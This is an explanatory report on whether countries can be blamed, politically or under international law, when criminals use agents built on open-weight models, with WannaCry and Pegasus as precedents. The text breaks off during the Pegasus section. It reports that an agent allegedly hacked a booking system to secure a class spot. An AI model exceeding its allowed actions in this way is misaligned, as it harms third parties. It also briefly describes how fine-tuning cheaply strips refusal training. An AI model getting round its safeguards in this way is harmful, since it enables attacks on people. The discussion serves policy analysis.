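# Blaming the country of origin of an open-weight AI model for harm done by agents built on it

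## Open-weight models, agents and the parties that could be blamed

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines and change it. Open-weight families include Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma from the United States, and DeepSeek, Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen from China. People increasingly turn such models into agents by connecting them to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that they can carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. If someone's agent does harm in another country, the government there has to decide whom to hold responsible, and one candidate is the model's country of origin.

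In a hypothetical incident, a company in country A trains a model and publishes the weights. Hobbyists in country B retrain it so that it stops refusing harmful requests, and upload the result under a new name. A man in country C downloads their version, connects it to a free program that lets a model operate a computer, and rents servers in country D with a stolen credit card. He tells the agent to find organisations with poor security and extort money from them. Two nights later the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in country E and encrypts the patient records, and the hospital cancels a week of surgery. Nobody in A, B or D has heard of the hospital, and the man in C may not have either.

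### The chain of parties

Seven parties had some part in this, counting the government of A.

| Party | In the incident | What it decides | What it can still do during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company in A | How to train and test the model, and whether to publish it | Almost nothing |
| Modifier | The hobbyists in B | Which safeguards to remove, what to call the copy | Delete its upload, though earlier downloads survive |
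| Repository | The site that distributes the file | What it checks, displays and takes down | Remove the page, with the same limit |
| Framework author | Whoever wrote the program that connects the model to tools | Default permissions, and whether the agent must ask before acting | Usually nothing, since the program runs on rented machines |
| Operator | The man in C | The goal, the tools, when to stop | Stop the agent |
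| Compute host | The rental company in D | Whom it rents to and what it monitors | Switch the servers off |
| Home state | The government of A | What developers on its territory may release | Question the developer; it has no hold on copies abroad |

In *Responsibility follows control* (2026), Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, describes open weights as an unbundling of control. A company that keeps its weights private typically trains the model, decides who gets access and chooses when to update it. Open weights spread those jobs among people who may never have met.

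In practice, one person can fill several of the table's roles, and the uploader may not be a person. On Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, software that identified itself as an agent created about one in seven new project pages in September 2026, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Operators also don't always choose what their agents do. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else.

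Other governments are also connected to the attack. C can arrest the operator if its police find him, and D can order the host to shut down the servers. A's connection is the oldest and, by the night of the attack, probably the weakest, because everything A could have regulated happened before the hobbyists downloaded the file.

### What publishing the weights changes

With a closed model, every request goes to computers that the developer controls or supervises. The developer can log the request, filter it, close the customer's account, or later replace the model with a safer one. If the man in C had used a closed model, its developer could have noticed that an account was being used to probe hospital servers through the night, and the police could have asked for the records.

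Once he has his own copy of the weights, he can run the model without sending anything back to A. The developer does not learn that he exists and cannot block him or repair his copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". It adds that licences do little to make up for this, because developers often have no good way to enforce bans on certain uses.

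The safeguards are no more secure. A developer trains its model to refuse harmful requests, but that training is in the same weights that it publishes. Anyone who has them can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples in which it complies until the refusals fade. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 study by the US government telecommunications agency NTIA, cites a 2023 experiment that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its performance. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while training it for something harmless, and standard tests often missed the change. The hobbyists in B might likewise have weakened the safeguards by accident while training the model to write better crime fiction.

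Altered copies can also lose the original model's name. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) traces model families on Hugging Face through a tag that records each model's parent, so it misses copies that lack the tag or were never uploaded. An investigator who seizes the servers in D may find a model with an unfamiliar name and have to work out its family from its behaviour or its weights.

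Users can also bypass closed models' safeguards through prompting, as NTIA acknowledges. But NTIA argues that a closed model's developer can respond, for instance by screening what users send, and that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

The other complication, which matters more for blame, is that many people who use an open-weight model never download it. They send requests to a company that runs it for them, and sometimes that company is the developer. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba distributes Qwen through its own cloud, including to business customers in Southeast Asia and Africa. Whoever runs such a service can log requests and cut a customer off, just as with a closed model. Saying that attackers "used an open-weight model" therefore leaves out whose computers it ran on, which is most of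 what one needs to know to work out who could have stopped them.

### How widely people use Chinese and American models

Open-weight models are now good enough for all this to matter. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best of them about four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the popular ones are Chinese. Lambert and Brand track Hugging Face downloads of about 1,500 leading language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models had reached 1.15 billion downloads and the American ones 723 million. A year earlier, the American models had led by 177 million to 97 million. The Chinese share is even larger among derivatives, which are models made by altering another model. Of the derivatives that appeared in February 2026, 70% descended from Chinese models.

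Hugging Face's totals cover far more models than Lambert and Brand's, so they are higher and the two sets are not comparable. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* reports that in August 2026 Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen for the year so far. Rai gives 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba claimed 3 billion downloads for Qwen and more than 300,000 derivatives, while Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives. Downloads from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, may explain some of the gap. By the end of November the number of Qwen derivatives had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report, Reynolds (2026), *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*.

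Some American models remain popular. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by late May 2026, about six times as many as the next model on Lambert and Brand's list. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights, and their count is the usual measure of its size.

Sorting models by country is harder than the totals suggest. Lambert and Brand go by where the releasing organisation has its headquarters, which they call an imperfect proxy. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads in the site's history to models from individuals or from groups with no clear geographic base. Many models also have origins in more than one country. Most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to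 the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports a South Korean think tank's study of 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August. Of these, 49.3% had a Chinese parent and 35.9% an American one. If an agent built on a South Korean model with a Chinese parent attacked a hospital, a government could blame either South Korea or China.

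Download counts also measure use only roughly. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files as a download, so automated test systems that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the figure, while a bank that serves all its customers from one downloaded copy counts once. Among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in Hugging Face's history, 华尔街见闻 reports, and probably few models that small could steer an agent through a long break-in. Traffic is a better measure where it is published. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to hosted models, ranks the ten busiest open models each month. In January 2026, Chinese models handled 72.7% of the traffic to those ten, though neither this figure nor the download counts show which models criminals use.

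They still bear on blame because of base rates. If most newly modified models descend from Chinese ones, a large share of the agents that criminals build will probably contain Chinese weights, whatever the Chinese government does or wants. An investigator who finds Qwen on a seized server therefore learns almost nothing about the Chinese government from that alone.

### Three senses of responsibility

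When the government of E asks who was responsible for what happened at the hospital, it could be asking any of three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Forensic attribution is the work of identifying the attacker from technical and other evidence. Investigators would look at the payment for the servers, the login times, and the account that was to receive the ransom. The model is a weak clue when millions of people could have downloaded it, but it helps if the altered version was rare or if the attacker left his instructions on the server.

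Legal attribution means deciding whether international law treats the attack as the act of a state. If the police find the man in C, his crime is his own unless he worked for a government or closely enough under one's direction. Without such a link, finding him gives E no case that A attacked it. E might still argue that some state failed in due diligence, its duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory, but E would have to prove that state's own inaction separately.

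A government can blame another country politically without identifying a culprit or building a legal case. E's foreign minister can announce the next morning that A's reckless AI industry has shut a hospital. The minister may be sincere or may be motivated by a trade dispute. Either way, the accusation can lead to bans or sanctions, so it deserves attention even when it is wrong.

Lawsuits over damages mostly concern companies. The hospital might sue the developer, the host or whoever customised the model, and Axios notes that open models make it harder to decide how much each should pay. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely under current law to make AI companies pay regardless of fault, at least if they see AI as socially useful. The hospital would then have to prove negligence. Winning against the company in A would not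 make the attack an act of A's government.

### Does responsibility follow control?

Buytaert argues that each party should answer for the choices it controlled, because control shows who could still have changed the outcome. His example is Drupal. Someone who runs a fraudulent website on Drupal is responsible for the fraud, not the Drupal project. The project is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws, because it controls that. In the hospital case, the man in C would answer for the extortion and the hobbyists for what they did to the safeguards. The host would answer for any warning signs it ignored, and the developer for its testing and its decision to publish.

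One objection is that publishing the weights is itself an exercise of control, and the largest in the chain, because the developer knowingly gives up every later chance to intervene. Buytaert, who favours open weights, accepts this for a model that would make mass-casualty harm much easier. Its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control, and a government could be right to block it. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence of an open-weight model that dangerous, but he expects one eventually. Ordinary fraud and abuse fall below his threshold, and an attack on one hospital probably does too. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University whom Axios also quotes, thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. That seems more convincing for a company that still runs its model than for one that published the weights a year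 ago.

Buytaert's list of responsible parties does not include the home state. But a government that can stop a release has control until the release decision is made. In August 2026, for example, TNW reported that Beijing was considering curbs on overseas access to China's best models. Under the principle, then, A can still be blamed, but only if it should have stopped this model's release given what it could have known at the time.

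The party with the most control is often the hardest to find. The man in C paid with a stolen card, so he is harder to trace than the developer or the government of A. If governments do assign blame according to control, then in real incidents they should pursue operators and hosts, and accuse a home state only where it directed the attack or had a real chance to prevent it. If they accuse a home state merely because a stranger downloaded the model, they are basing blame on something other than control.

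## When international law makes a state answerable for software from its territory

International law does not make a country answer for everything that strangers do with things made there. If E's government wants to make a legal case against another state over the attack on its hospital, its lawyers will probably start with the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly to write down and develop international law. The 59 articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as rules that bind every state.

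Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act if an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. E can therefore build a case against A, the home state of the model's developer, in two ways. It can argue that the attack was A's own act, which would make A responsible for the encrypted records and the cancelled surgery. Or it can accept that a stranger carried out the attack and argue that A broke a duty of its own by not preventing it. A would then be responsible only for what its officials did or failed to do.

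E also has to identify the obligation that was breached, because the Articles only cover what follows from a breach. States can disagree about this even when one government has clearly hacked another. Many states would call the hack a violation of sovereignty. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty is not a separate rule that cyber operations can breach, and it would ask whether the hack was an unlawful intervention in the victim state's affairs.

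If E proves both elements, the responsible state must end the breach and repair the damage. E may also take countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending its duties under a treaty with that state. But E needs no such proof to keep A's models out of its ministries or to cancel a state visit, unless it has promised A otherwise, for instance in a trade agreement. This is partly why political blame can extend far beyond legal responsibility.

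### Officials, public powers and adopted acts

Private conduct is not normally the act of a state, but the Articles set out exceptions. Under Article 4, a state answers for its organs, including ministries, courts, police, armies and regional governments. Under Article 7, it answers for them even when they exceed their orders. If the man in C were a military hacker who extorted the hospital in that capacity, C would be responsible even if his commander had told him to leave hospitals alone. If he did it from home for his own profit, the attack would be private, even if he used skills he had learned at work.

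Article 5 extends this to bodies that are not state organs but hold public powers by law. One of the Commission's examples is a railway company with police powers. The state is responsible for the company's use of those powers, but not for its ticket sales.

Article 8 matters more for hackers, since governments often work through people they do not employ. A private person's conduct counts as the state's if that person was in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the particular conduct that E complains of. An AI agent is not a "person" under Article 8, so a court would presumably treat it as the operator's tool and ask whether a state instructed, directed or controlled the operator.

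Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for an act by adopting it afterwards. The Commission's example is the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants who were not at first acting for Iran. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue, to put pressure on the United States, and other Iranian authorities complied. From then on, holding the hostages was an act of Iran. Verbal approval alone would not have made it one. Similarly, C would probably not adopt the attack if its president congratulated the attacker on television, but it might if its diplomats took over the ransom talks and kept the records locked until E made concessions.

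### Effective control

In *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, addressed how much control a state must have, which is also the question under Article 8. The United States had backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court found that it had largely financed, trained, armed and organised one of the contra forces, selected leaders and helped choose targets. The Court still did not treat the contras' alleged abuses of civilians and prisoners as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place.

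In the same judgment, the Court did attribute the mining of Nicaraguan ports to the United States. People paid by an American government agency had laid the mines on its instructions and under the supervision of American agents.

The Court still held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, ruling by twelve votes to three that arming and training them breached the duty not to intervene in another state. In 1983 the United States had also produced a manual on psychological operations in guerrilla war and distributed it to the contras. The Court found by fourteen votes to one that the manual had encouraged violations of humanitarian law, but it found no basis for treating any resulting violations as acts of the United States. The manual is probably the closest parallel in the case to a published model. A private company that releases general-purpose weights is further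 from the harm, because it is not a government, has no particular user in mind and recommends no crime. A government that trained a model to break into networks and gave it to a rebel group would be much closer. It could well be responsible for supplying the model, though not automatically for every break-in.

In its 2007 judgment in Bosnia v. Serbia, the International Court of Justice applied the test to the massacre at Srebrenica in July 1995, when Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men. Belgrade had given those forces substantial support and paid some of their officers' salaries. The Court held that general support for the perpetrators was not enough, and that Bosnia had to prove that Belgrade gave instructions or exercised effective control in each operation in which the violations occurred. It found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or controlled the killings, so it did not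 attribute the genocide to Serbia.

Some judges think this is too strict. In its 1999 Tadić judgment, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a test of "overall control". A state meets that test if it finances and equips an armed group and also helps plan and supervise the group's military operations; finance and equipment alone are not enough. The Commission points out that the tribunal was trying individuals, not deciding state responsibility. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh, dissenting in the Bosnian case, would have used overall control where a state and an armed group share a criminal aim. He also thought the Court should have sought Serbian defence records, because a state that hides its links to a group holds the evidence its accuser needs.

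That complaint would apply to many hacking cases, and the choice of test could decide E's dispute with C. If an intelligence service funded a gang and helped plan its campaign but left it to pick the victims, the service could have overall control of the gang without effective control of the attack on the hospital. The choice makes no difference for A, which meets neither test because publishing weights does not involve a government in planning anything.

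### Knowingly helping another state

If C's government did carry out the attack, E might accuse A of helping. Article 16 covers a state that aids another state's wrongful act. Its text requires that the helper know the circumstances and that the act would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. The Commission's commentary adds that the helper must have intended to make the wrongful act easier. A state that gives material or financial aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will use it illegally.

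A published model is an unusual form of aid because C's hackers received it on the same terms as everyone else. E would have to show that A's officials, not just the company, provided it to help C attack. The help need not have been essential, but if the attack would clearly have happened anyway, the helping state does not have to compensate for the attack itself. Since several comparable models are available for download, A could argue that C would have used another. If E took A to the International Court of Justice, the case might fail unless C agreed to take part, because the Court will not rule on one state's responsibility when it would first have to judge the conduct of an absent state.

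These tests come out as follows in the hospital case.

| Test | Home state (A) | Compute host's state (D) | Operator's state (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ or public powers (Arts. 4 and 5) | Not met: a private company published the weights | Not met: a private company rented out servers | Met if the man attacked in an official capacity |
| Instructions, direction or control (Art. 8) | Not met: A had no contact with him | Not met, for the same reason | Met if C ordered or controlled this attack |
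| Adoption (Art. 11) | Only if A made the attack its own | Only if D did | Only if C did |
| Aid to another state (Art. 16) | Irrelevant if the attacker is private; if he acted for C, E must prove A's knowledge and intent | The same, though servers are a closer link than weights | Irrelevant, as C would be the attacker |

### A state's duty to stop harm from its territory

E's second way to build a case is due diligence. The leading decision is the International Court of Justice's ruling in the Corfu Channel case. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the channel, in Albanian waters, and the court counted 45 dead and 42 wounded. Britain could not prove that Albania had laid the mines, but according to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, the judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge. Albania should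 therefore have warned the ships. The underlying principle is that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights, according to an extract in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016).

The Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada, which ended in 1941, applied a similar idea to pollution. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

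A state can meet this duty and still fail to prevent the harm. In the Bosnian case, the Court held by twelve votes to three that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the massacre, even though the massacre itself was not attributable to Serbia. Serbia could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk of genocide, had unusual influence over the killers, and did nothing. The Court did not require Serbia to have known for certain that genocide was coming. That duty came from the Genocide Convention, so the ruling applies to cyberattacks only by analogy.

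The duty is fairly easy to apply to D, where the servers are. D has probably done nothing wrong before anyone notices the attack, because the duty depends on knowledge and few governments accept that they must monitor every rented server. Once E sends D the servers' addresses, D knows about the attack, and the hosting company can switch the servers off within minutes. If D's authorities do nothing for a week while the agent attacks other hospitals, E has a good case against D. C is in a similar position once E can tell C's police who the man is, although finding and arresting him takes longer.

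### Is publishing weights a use of territory?

A's position is harder to settle, partly because the source of harm in these cases was still in the state's territory when the harm occurred. The mines were in Albanian waters when the ships hit them, and the smelter was operating in Canada. The company trained the model and uploaded the file in A, but the weights were running in D during the attack, which would have gone ahead even if A had lost all electricity.

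E could reply that the smelter's fumes also did their damage after leaving Canada, and that the relevant activity was the one that released them. Training and publishing a model are activities on A's territory, and A can regulate them. But fumes drift across a border without anyone's help, while the model was used against the hospital only because the hobbyists in B removed the safeguards and the man in C chose a criminal goal. To treat the release as the harmful use of territory, E would have to argue that A could have foreseen these later choices well enough to guard against them.

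The wording that lawyers have proposed for cyberspace does not help E much. ORF's *The responsibility to inspect due diligence in cyberspace* explains Rule 5 of the Tallinn Manual, a set of rules that independent experts drew up for cyber warfare. Under Rule 5, a state must not knowingly allow harmful and unlawful use of "cyber infrastructure located in its territory", or of infrastructure under its government's exclusive control. That describes D's servers exactly, but it describes A's file only while somebody is using a copy in A. If the man had sent his requests to the developer's own service instead of downloading the model, A's territory would have been in use throughout the attack, and A would be in the same position as D.

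The Manual's experts also disagreed about whether a state must prevent such acts or only react to them. A's decisions before the release hardly matter unless A had a duty to prevent them. If it did, E could ask whether A required safety tests, and whether those tests would have caught this kind of misuse. Boutin, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that states can incur responsibility as early as development, if they fail to ensure that AI systems comply with the states' international obligations. She is writing about AI that armed forces build or buy, though she thinks many of her arguments apply more widely. Extending this one to a general-purpose model published by a private company would be a considerable step, because the government neither ordered the model nor uses it.

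E would also have to show what A knew. General knowledge that criminals will misuse some models cannot be enough, because every state with an AI industry would then be in permanent breach. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court refused to infer Albania's knowledge of the minefield merely from its control of its waters, and relied on facts about that particular minefield. By analogy, E would have to show that A knew something specific about this model or this group of attackers, such as that the model had broken into hospital networks unaided in a test before release.

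Even then, A has to do only what it reasonably can, which is not much once the model has been released. It could order the company to take down its own copy, ask repositories to remove altered ones, have the company's engineers help E recognise the model's behaviour, and warn other governments. The duty to warn might be the most realistic, because A can still do it when the model can't be recalled, and because the Court faulted Albania for failing to warn the ships.

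### Governments disagree about whether the duty binds

All of this assumes that due diligence is binding law in cyberspace, and governments do not agree that it is. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on norms for state behaviour online, including that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025) notes that these norms are voluntary. A later UN group explained in 2021 that, under this norm, states are expected to take reasonable steps, within their capacity, to end such ongoing activity in their territory. This again applies far more naturally to D's servers than to a file that A's company released last year.

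Estonia, France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands are among the states that consider due diligence a binding duty. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, also treats it as binding, but lists Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand among the states that have called it a voluntary norm. Israel said in 2020, in a statement CCDCOE quotes, that the concept works in fields such as environmental law but has not yet become a binding rule for cyberspace. The American government said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general duty. European and Chinese views also differ, as EU Cyber Direct's *Due Diligence* discusses. The dispute was still open when UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, announced a meeting on it in *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026).

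So E's legal case depends partly on whom it accuses and on what it has said about due diligence. If E has spent years telling the UN that due diligence is voluntary, it will struggle to accuse A of breaking a binding duty. The United States would face this problem if it brought such a claim over a Chinese model. It could still accuse China of ignoring a norm that both countries endorsed, but that would be political blame and would not entitle the United States to take countermeasures.

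### State-owned developers, promoted releases and ignored warnings

A's government has an easy case in the original story because it is a bystander. Owning the developer would not, by itself, change much. The Commission starts from the position that a company is separate from its owner, so a state-owned company's conduct is not normally attributable to the state. It cites a claims tribunal's decision that Iran was not responsible when a state-owned oil company in effect seized property, because nobody had proved that the government had used its ownership to direct the seizure.

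If the government used its ownership to bring about a particular result, for example if a minister ordered the company to publish this model, the publication would probably be A's act. But the attack would still be the act of the man in C. To hold A responsible for the publication itself, E would need a rule that forbids a state to publish such a model, and no treaty contains one. E would have to rely on due diligence instead, though its case would be stronger than without the order, since A could hardly claim not to have known about a release it had ordered.

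A government may also promote open models without owning any, through subsidies, cheap computing or public praise. This variant is closest to real policy, since Beijing supports open models and Washington has chosen to leave weights free to export. Such promotion is unlikely to make the state responsible for harm done with the models. The United States armed the contras for a war and heavily subsidized them, yet their abuses were not attributed to it. Under Article 5, a state is also not responsible for an activity merely because its laws permit it. The Commission even says that a state that incites another to break the law is generally not responsible unless it also gives concrete support or directs the act. Encouraging a company to publish software with many lawful uses falls well short of that.

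A warning to A would strengthen E's case more than either ownership or subsidies would. Suppose E's investigators trace three hospital attacks to altered copies of the model. They send A the evidence, with a test showing that the developer's next version breaks into the same systems faster. A's officials read it and do nothing. Two months later the company publishes the new version, and the man in C downloads it and attacks a fourth hospital. In that case, A knew of the specific danger before the release and could easily have demanded a delay or better safeguards.

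E could still lose. Serbia had close ties to the men who carried out the massacre, whereas A has no link to the man in C and no influence over him. Even if E won, it might receive no money. The Court gave Bosnia a formal declaration that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent the genocide, but no compensation for that failure, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that Serbia's best efforts would have averted the genocide. A would similarly argue that the man already had the older version or could have used another country's model.

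### What a launching state owes

The Articles apply only to wrongful acts. States can also agree to pay for damage from lawful activities, and they have done so for space. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim does not have to prove fault or knowledge. A launching state is one that launches the object, pays someone else to launch it, or provides the territory or facility for the launch, so a private company's rocket can make its host country liable.

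In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent about C$14 million on the search and clean-up, and claimed C$6,041,174.70 from the Soviet Union. A treaty supported the claim and there was no doubt whose satellite it was, but the Soviet Union did not settle until 1981, when it agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting liability.

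A rule like this is attractive for AI because a developer that publishes weights also sends out something it cannot call back. E would not have to argue about territory and knowledge, and A would have a strong reason to check models before their release. The rule would also leave someone to pay when the operator has no money or cannot be found.

But satellites usually do damage by falling, with no criminal involved. The Convention excuses a launching state only for serious fault or intent on the claimant's side, so the state might well have to pay even if a hacker had brought its satellite down. That would be rare for satellites, whereas deliberate misuse by strangers is the main case for open-weight models. Under a similar rule, A would in effect be insuring the world against other countries' criminals, and could have to pay even if D had ignored E's calls.

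It would also be hard to identify a model's launching state. Launching states can register a satellite and say where it came from, but an altered model may have origins in several countries. Under the Convention, states that jointly launch an object are each liable for the whole damage. If the same rule applied to models, E could choose which of these countries to pursue, and might choose the one it already disliked.

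### Carrying other liability schemes over to AI

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026), of the London School of Economics, argues that most work on AI risk concentrates on preventing harm and neglects what happens to victims afterwards, especially across borders. The paper looks for models in schemes for vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear accidents and environmental damage. One of its examples is a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on Llama. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the company's liability may be relatively clear, but the liability of Llama's foreign developer is unsettled.

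The nuclear scheme is the most developed of these. American companies were reluctant to build reactors in the 1950s because one accident could have bankrupted them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators accepted strict liability and had to buy private insurance, up to a limit that Tran puts at $50–65 million. The federal government covered damage above that limit. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Covax, the WHO and UNICEF set up schemes that paid people with vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault, including in countries whose courts could not have handled the claims.

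With a fund of this kind, E's hospital could recover its losses without anyone having to decide whether A was to blame, so E's government would have one less reason to accuse A. Compensation after a vaccine injury is mostly separate from blame in the same way.

It is less clear who should pay into the fund. A nuclear plant has a known operator with a licence and an insurer, but the operator in the hospital case is a criminal with a stolen credit card. The fund could charge developers instead, but a company that gives its weights away may earn nothing from the copy that does the damage, and it might stop publishing them. Compute hosts would be easier to charge because they have paying customers and can record what those customers do. Tran also reports an objection to public money. Vaccines serve the public, whereas private companies develop most AI for profit, so a state-backed fund could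 leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the gains. It might also make companies less careful. If the fund covers extortion, hospitals might also spend less on security because they expect it to pay.

Tran's paper does not propose a particular institution because the political and economic barriers to a binding agreement are so large. The United States and China would have to agree on each country's share, and no formula would be neutral. If contributions were based on downloads, Chinese developers would currently pay the most, and Beijing could reasonably object that downloads do not measure harm. If they were based on actual damage, investigators would have to trace the model behind every attack, and the two governments would again argue about whose model it was.

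## WannaCry and Pegasus: blame for hacking tools that came from another country

Governments had to decide whom to blame for attacks with foreign tools before anyone built agents on open-weight models. In the WannaCry attack of May 2017, North Korean hackers locked computers around the world with the help of code stolen from an American intelligence agency. In 2021 journalists reported that several governments had used Pegasus, Israeli spyware, against reporters, dissidents and possibly the president of France. Both home states were more involved with the tools than country A is with the model in the hospital case, because the American government had made its tool and the Israeli government had approved the exports.

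### The WannaCry attack

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from machine to machine without anyone directing it. It got into each machine using an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, in this case Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the exploit for its own operations, but it was stolen, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put it online in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch for the flaw on 14 March, but many organisations had not installed it when the worm began to spread on 12 May.

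The attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The Foreign Office (2017) later put the total at 300,000 computers in 150 countries. The attackers had not singled out Britain's National Health Service, but the worm locked staff at 34 of England's 236 hospital and other health trusts out of their devices. It disrupted at least 46 more trusts, some of which had shut down their own systems as a precaution, and infected 595 family doctors' practices. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Officials counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true figure was above 19,000. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a kill switch in the worm, which stopped it locking more machines.

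The auditors also found failings within the NHS. Every infected NHS organisation had been running either Windows without the patch or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. The NHS's technology body had sent urgent alerts in March and April. It had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

### Who took the blame for WannaCry

Soon after the WannaCry attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that the exploit had been stolen from the NSA and that the attack showed why governments should not stockpile software flaws. He compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Smith accepted that Microsoft had the first responsibility for securing its products, and said that customers had to install updates. But he also called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that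 would require governments to report flaws to the software's maker rather than keep, sell or use them.

Vladimir Putin took up the accusation on 15 May, when reporters in China asked him about claims that Russia was behind the attack. He therefore had an obvious reason to blame someone else. According to the Kremlin's *Replies to journalists’ questions* (2017), he said Microsoft had already blamed American security agencies. He complained that Washington had rejected a Russian offer of a cybersecurity agreement the year before, and he called for high-level political talks. He did not ask for compensation, and he described the damage to Russia as insubstantial.

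Seven months later, at a White House (2017) briefing on 19 December, President Trump's homeland security adviser, Tom Bossert, said that North Korea's government had directed the attack and used intermediaries to carry it out. Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined the accusation. Bossert said that the evidence included links to tools, infrastructure and working habits that investigators already associated with North Korea. The attackers had assembled WannaCry from several sources, and he said that the way they combined the parts helped to identify them.

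When a reporter asked how much the NSA was to blame, Bossert replied, "No, not at all." He said the North Koreans had taken a vulnerability, turned it into a weapon and used it recklessly. He conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better, but said it disclosed almost 90% of the flaws it found and kept the rest for national security.

Bossert is right that North Korea chose to launch a worm that would lock hospital computers. But "not at all" is too strong if actors are responsible for what they control. The NSA, not North Korea, had decided to keep the flaw secret instead of reporting it. The agency was not the attacker, but it was supposed to guard the exploit.

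Although WannaCry had hit British hospitals, Lord Ahmad, the Foreign Office minister who announced the British finding on the same day, did not mention the NSA in his statement. He blamed the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. The penalties that followed were also aimed at North Korea. Britain later sanctioned Chosun Expo, an organisation linked to Lazarus, for supporting the attack, according to the NCSC (2021), the British government's cyber security centre.

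No state appears to have sought compensation or any other legal remedy from the United States. A claimant would have had one advantage that E lacks against A, because the NSA is part of the American state and nobody could dispute that building and keeping the exploit were acts of that state. But the claimant would have struggled to name a rule that those acts broke. No treaty obliged governments to report software flaws, which is why Smith was proposing one. The claimant would also have had to explain why its own computers lacked a patch that had been available for two months. Britain would also have had to quarrel publicly with its closest intelligence partner over an attack that both governments attributed to North Korea.

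### Pegasus and the Israeli export licences

The governments that use Pegasus bought it, rather than stole it, from NSO Group, a private Israeli company. It lets them copy everything on a phone and switch on the microphone and camera. NSO says that only intelligence and law enforcement agencies use it, and Mexican police reportedly used it to hunt for the drug lord known as El Chapo. But researchers at the University of Toronto reported in 2016 that the United Arab Emirates had used it against a human rights defender. A year later the New York Times found that Mexico's government was also using it against lawyers and journalists.

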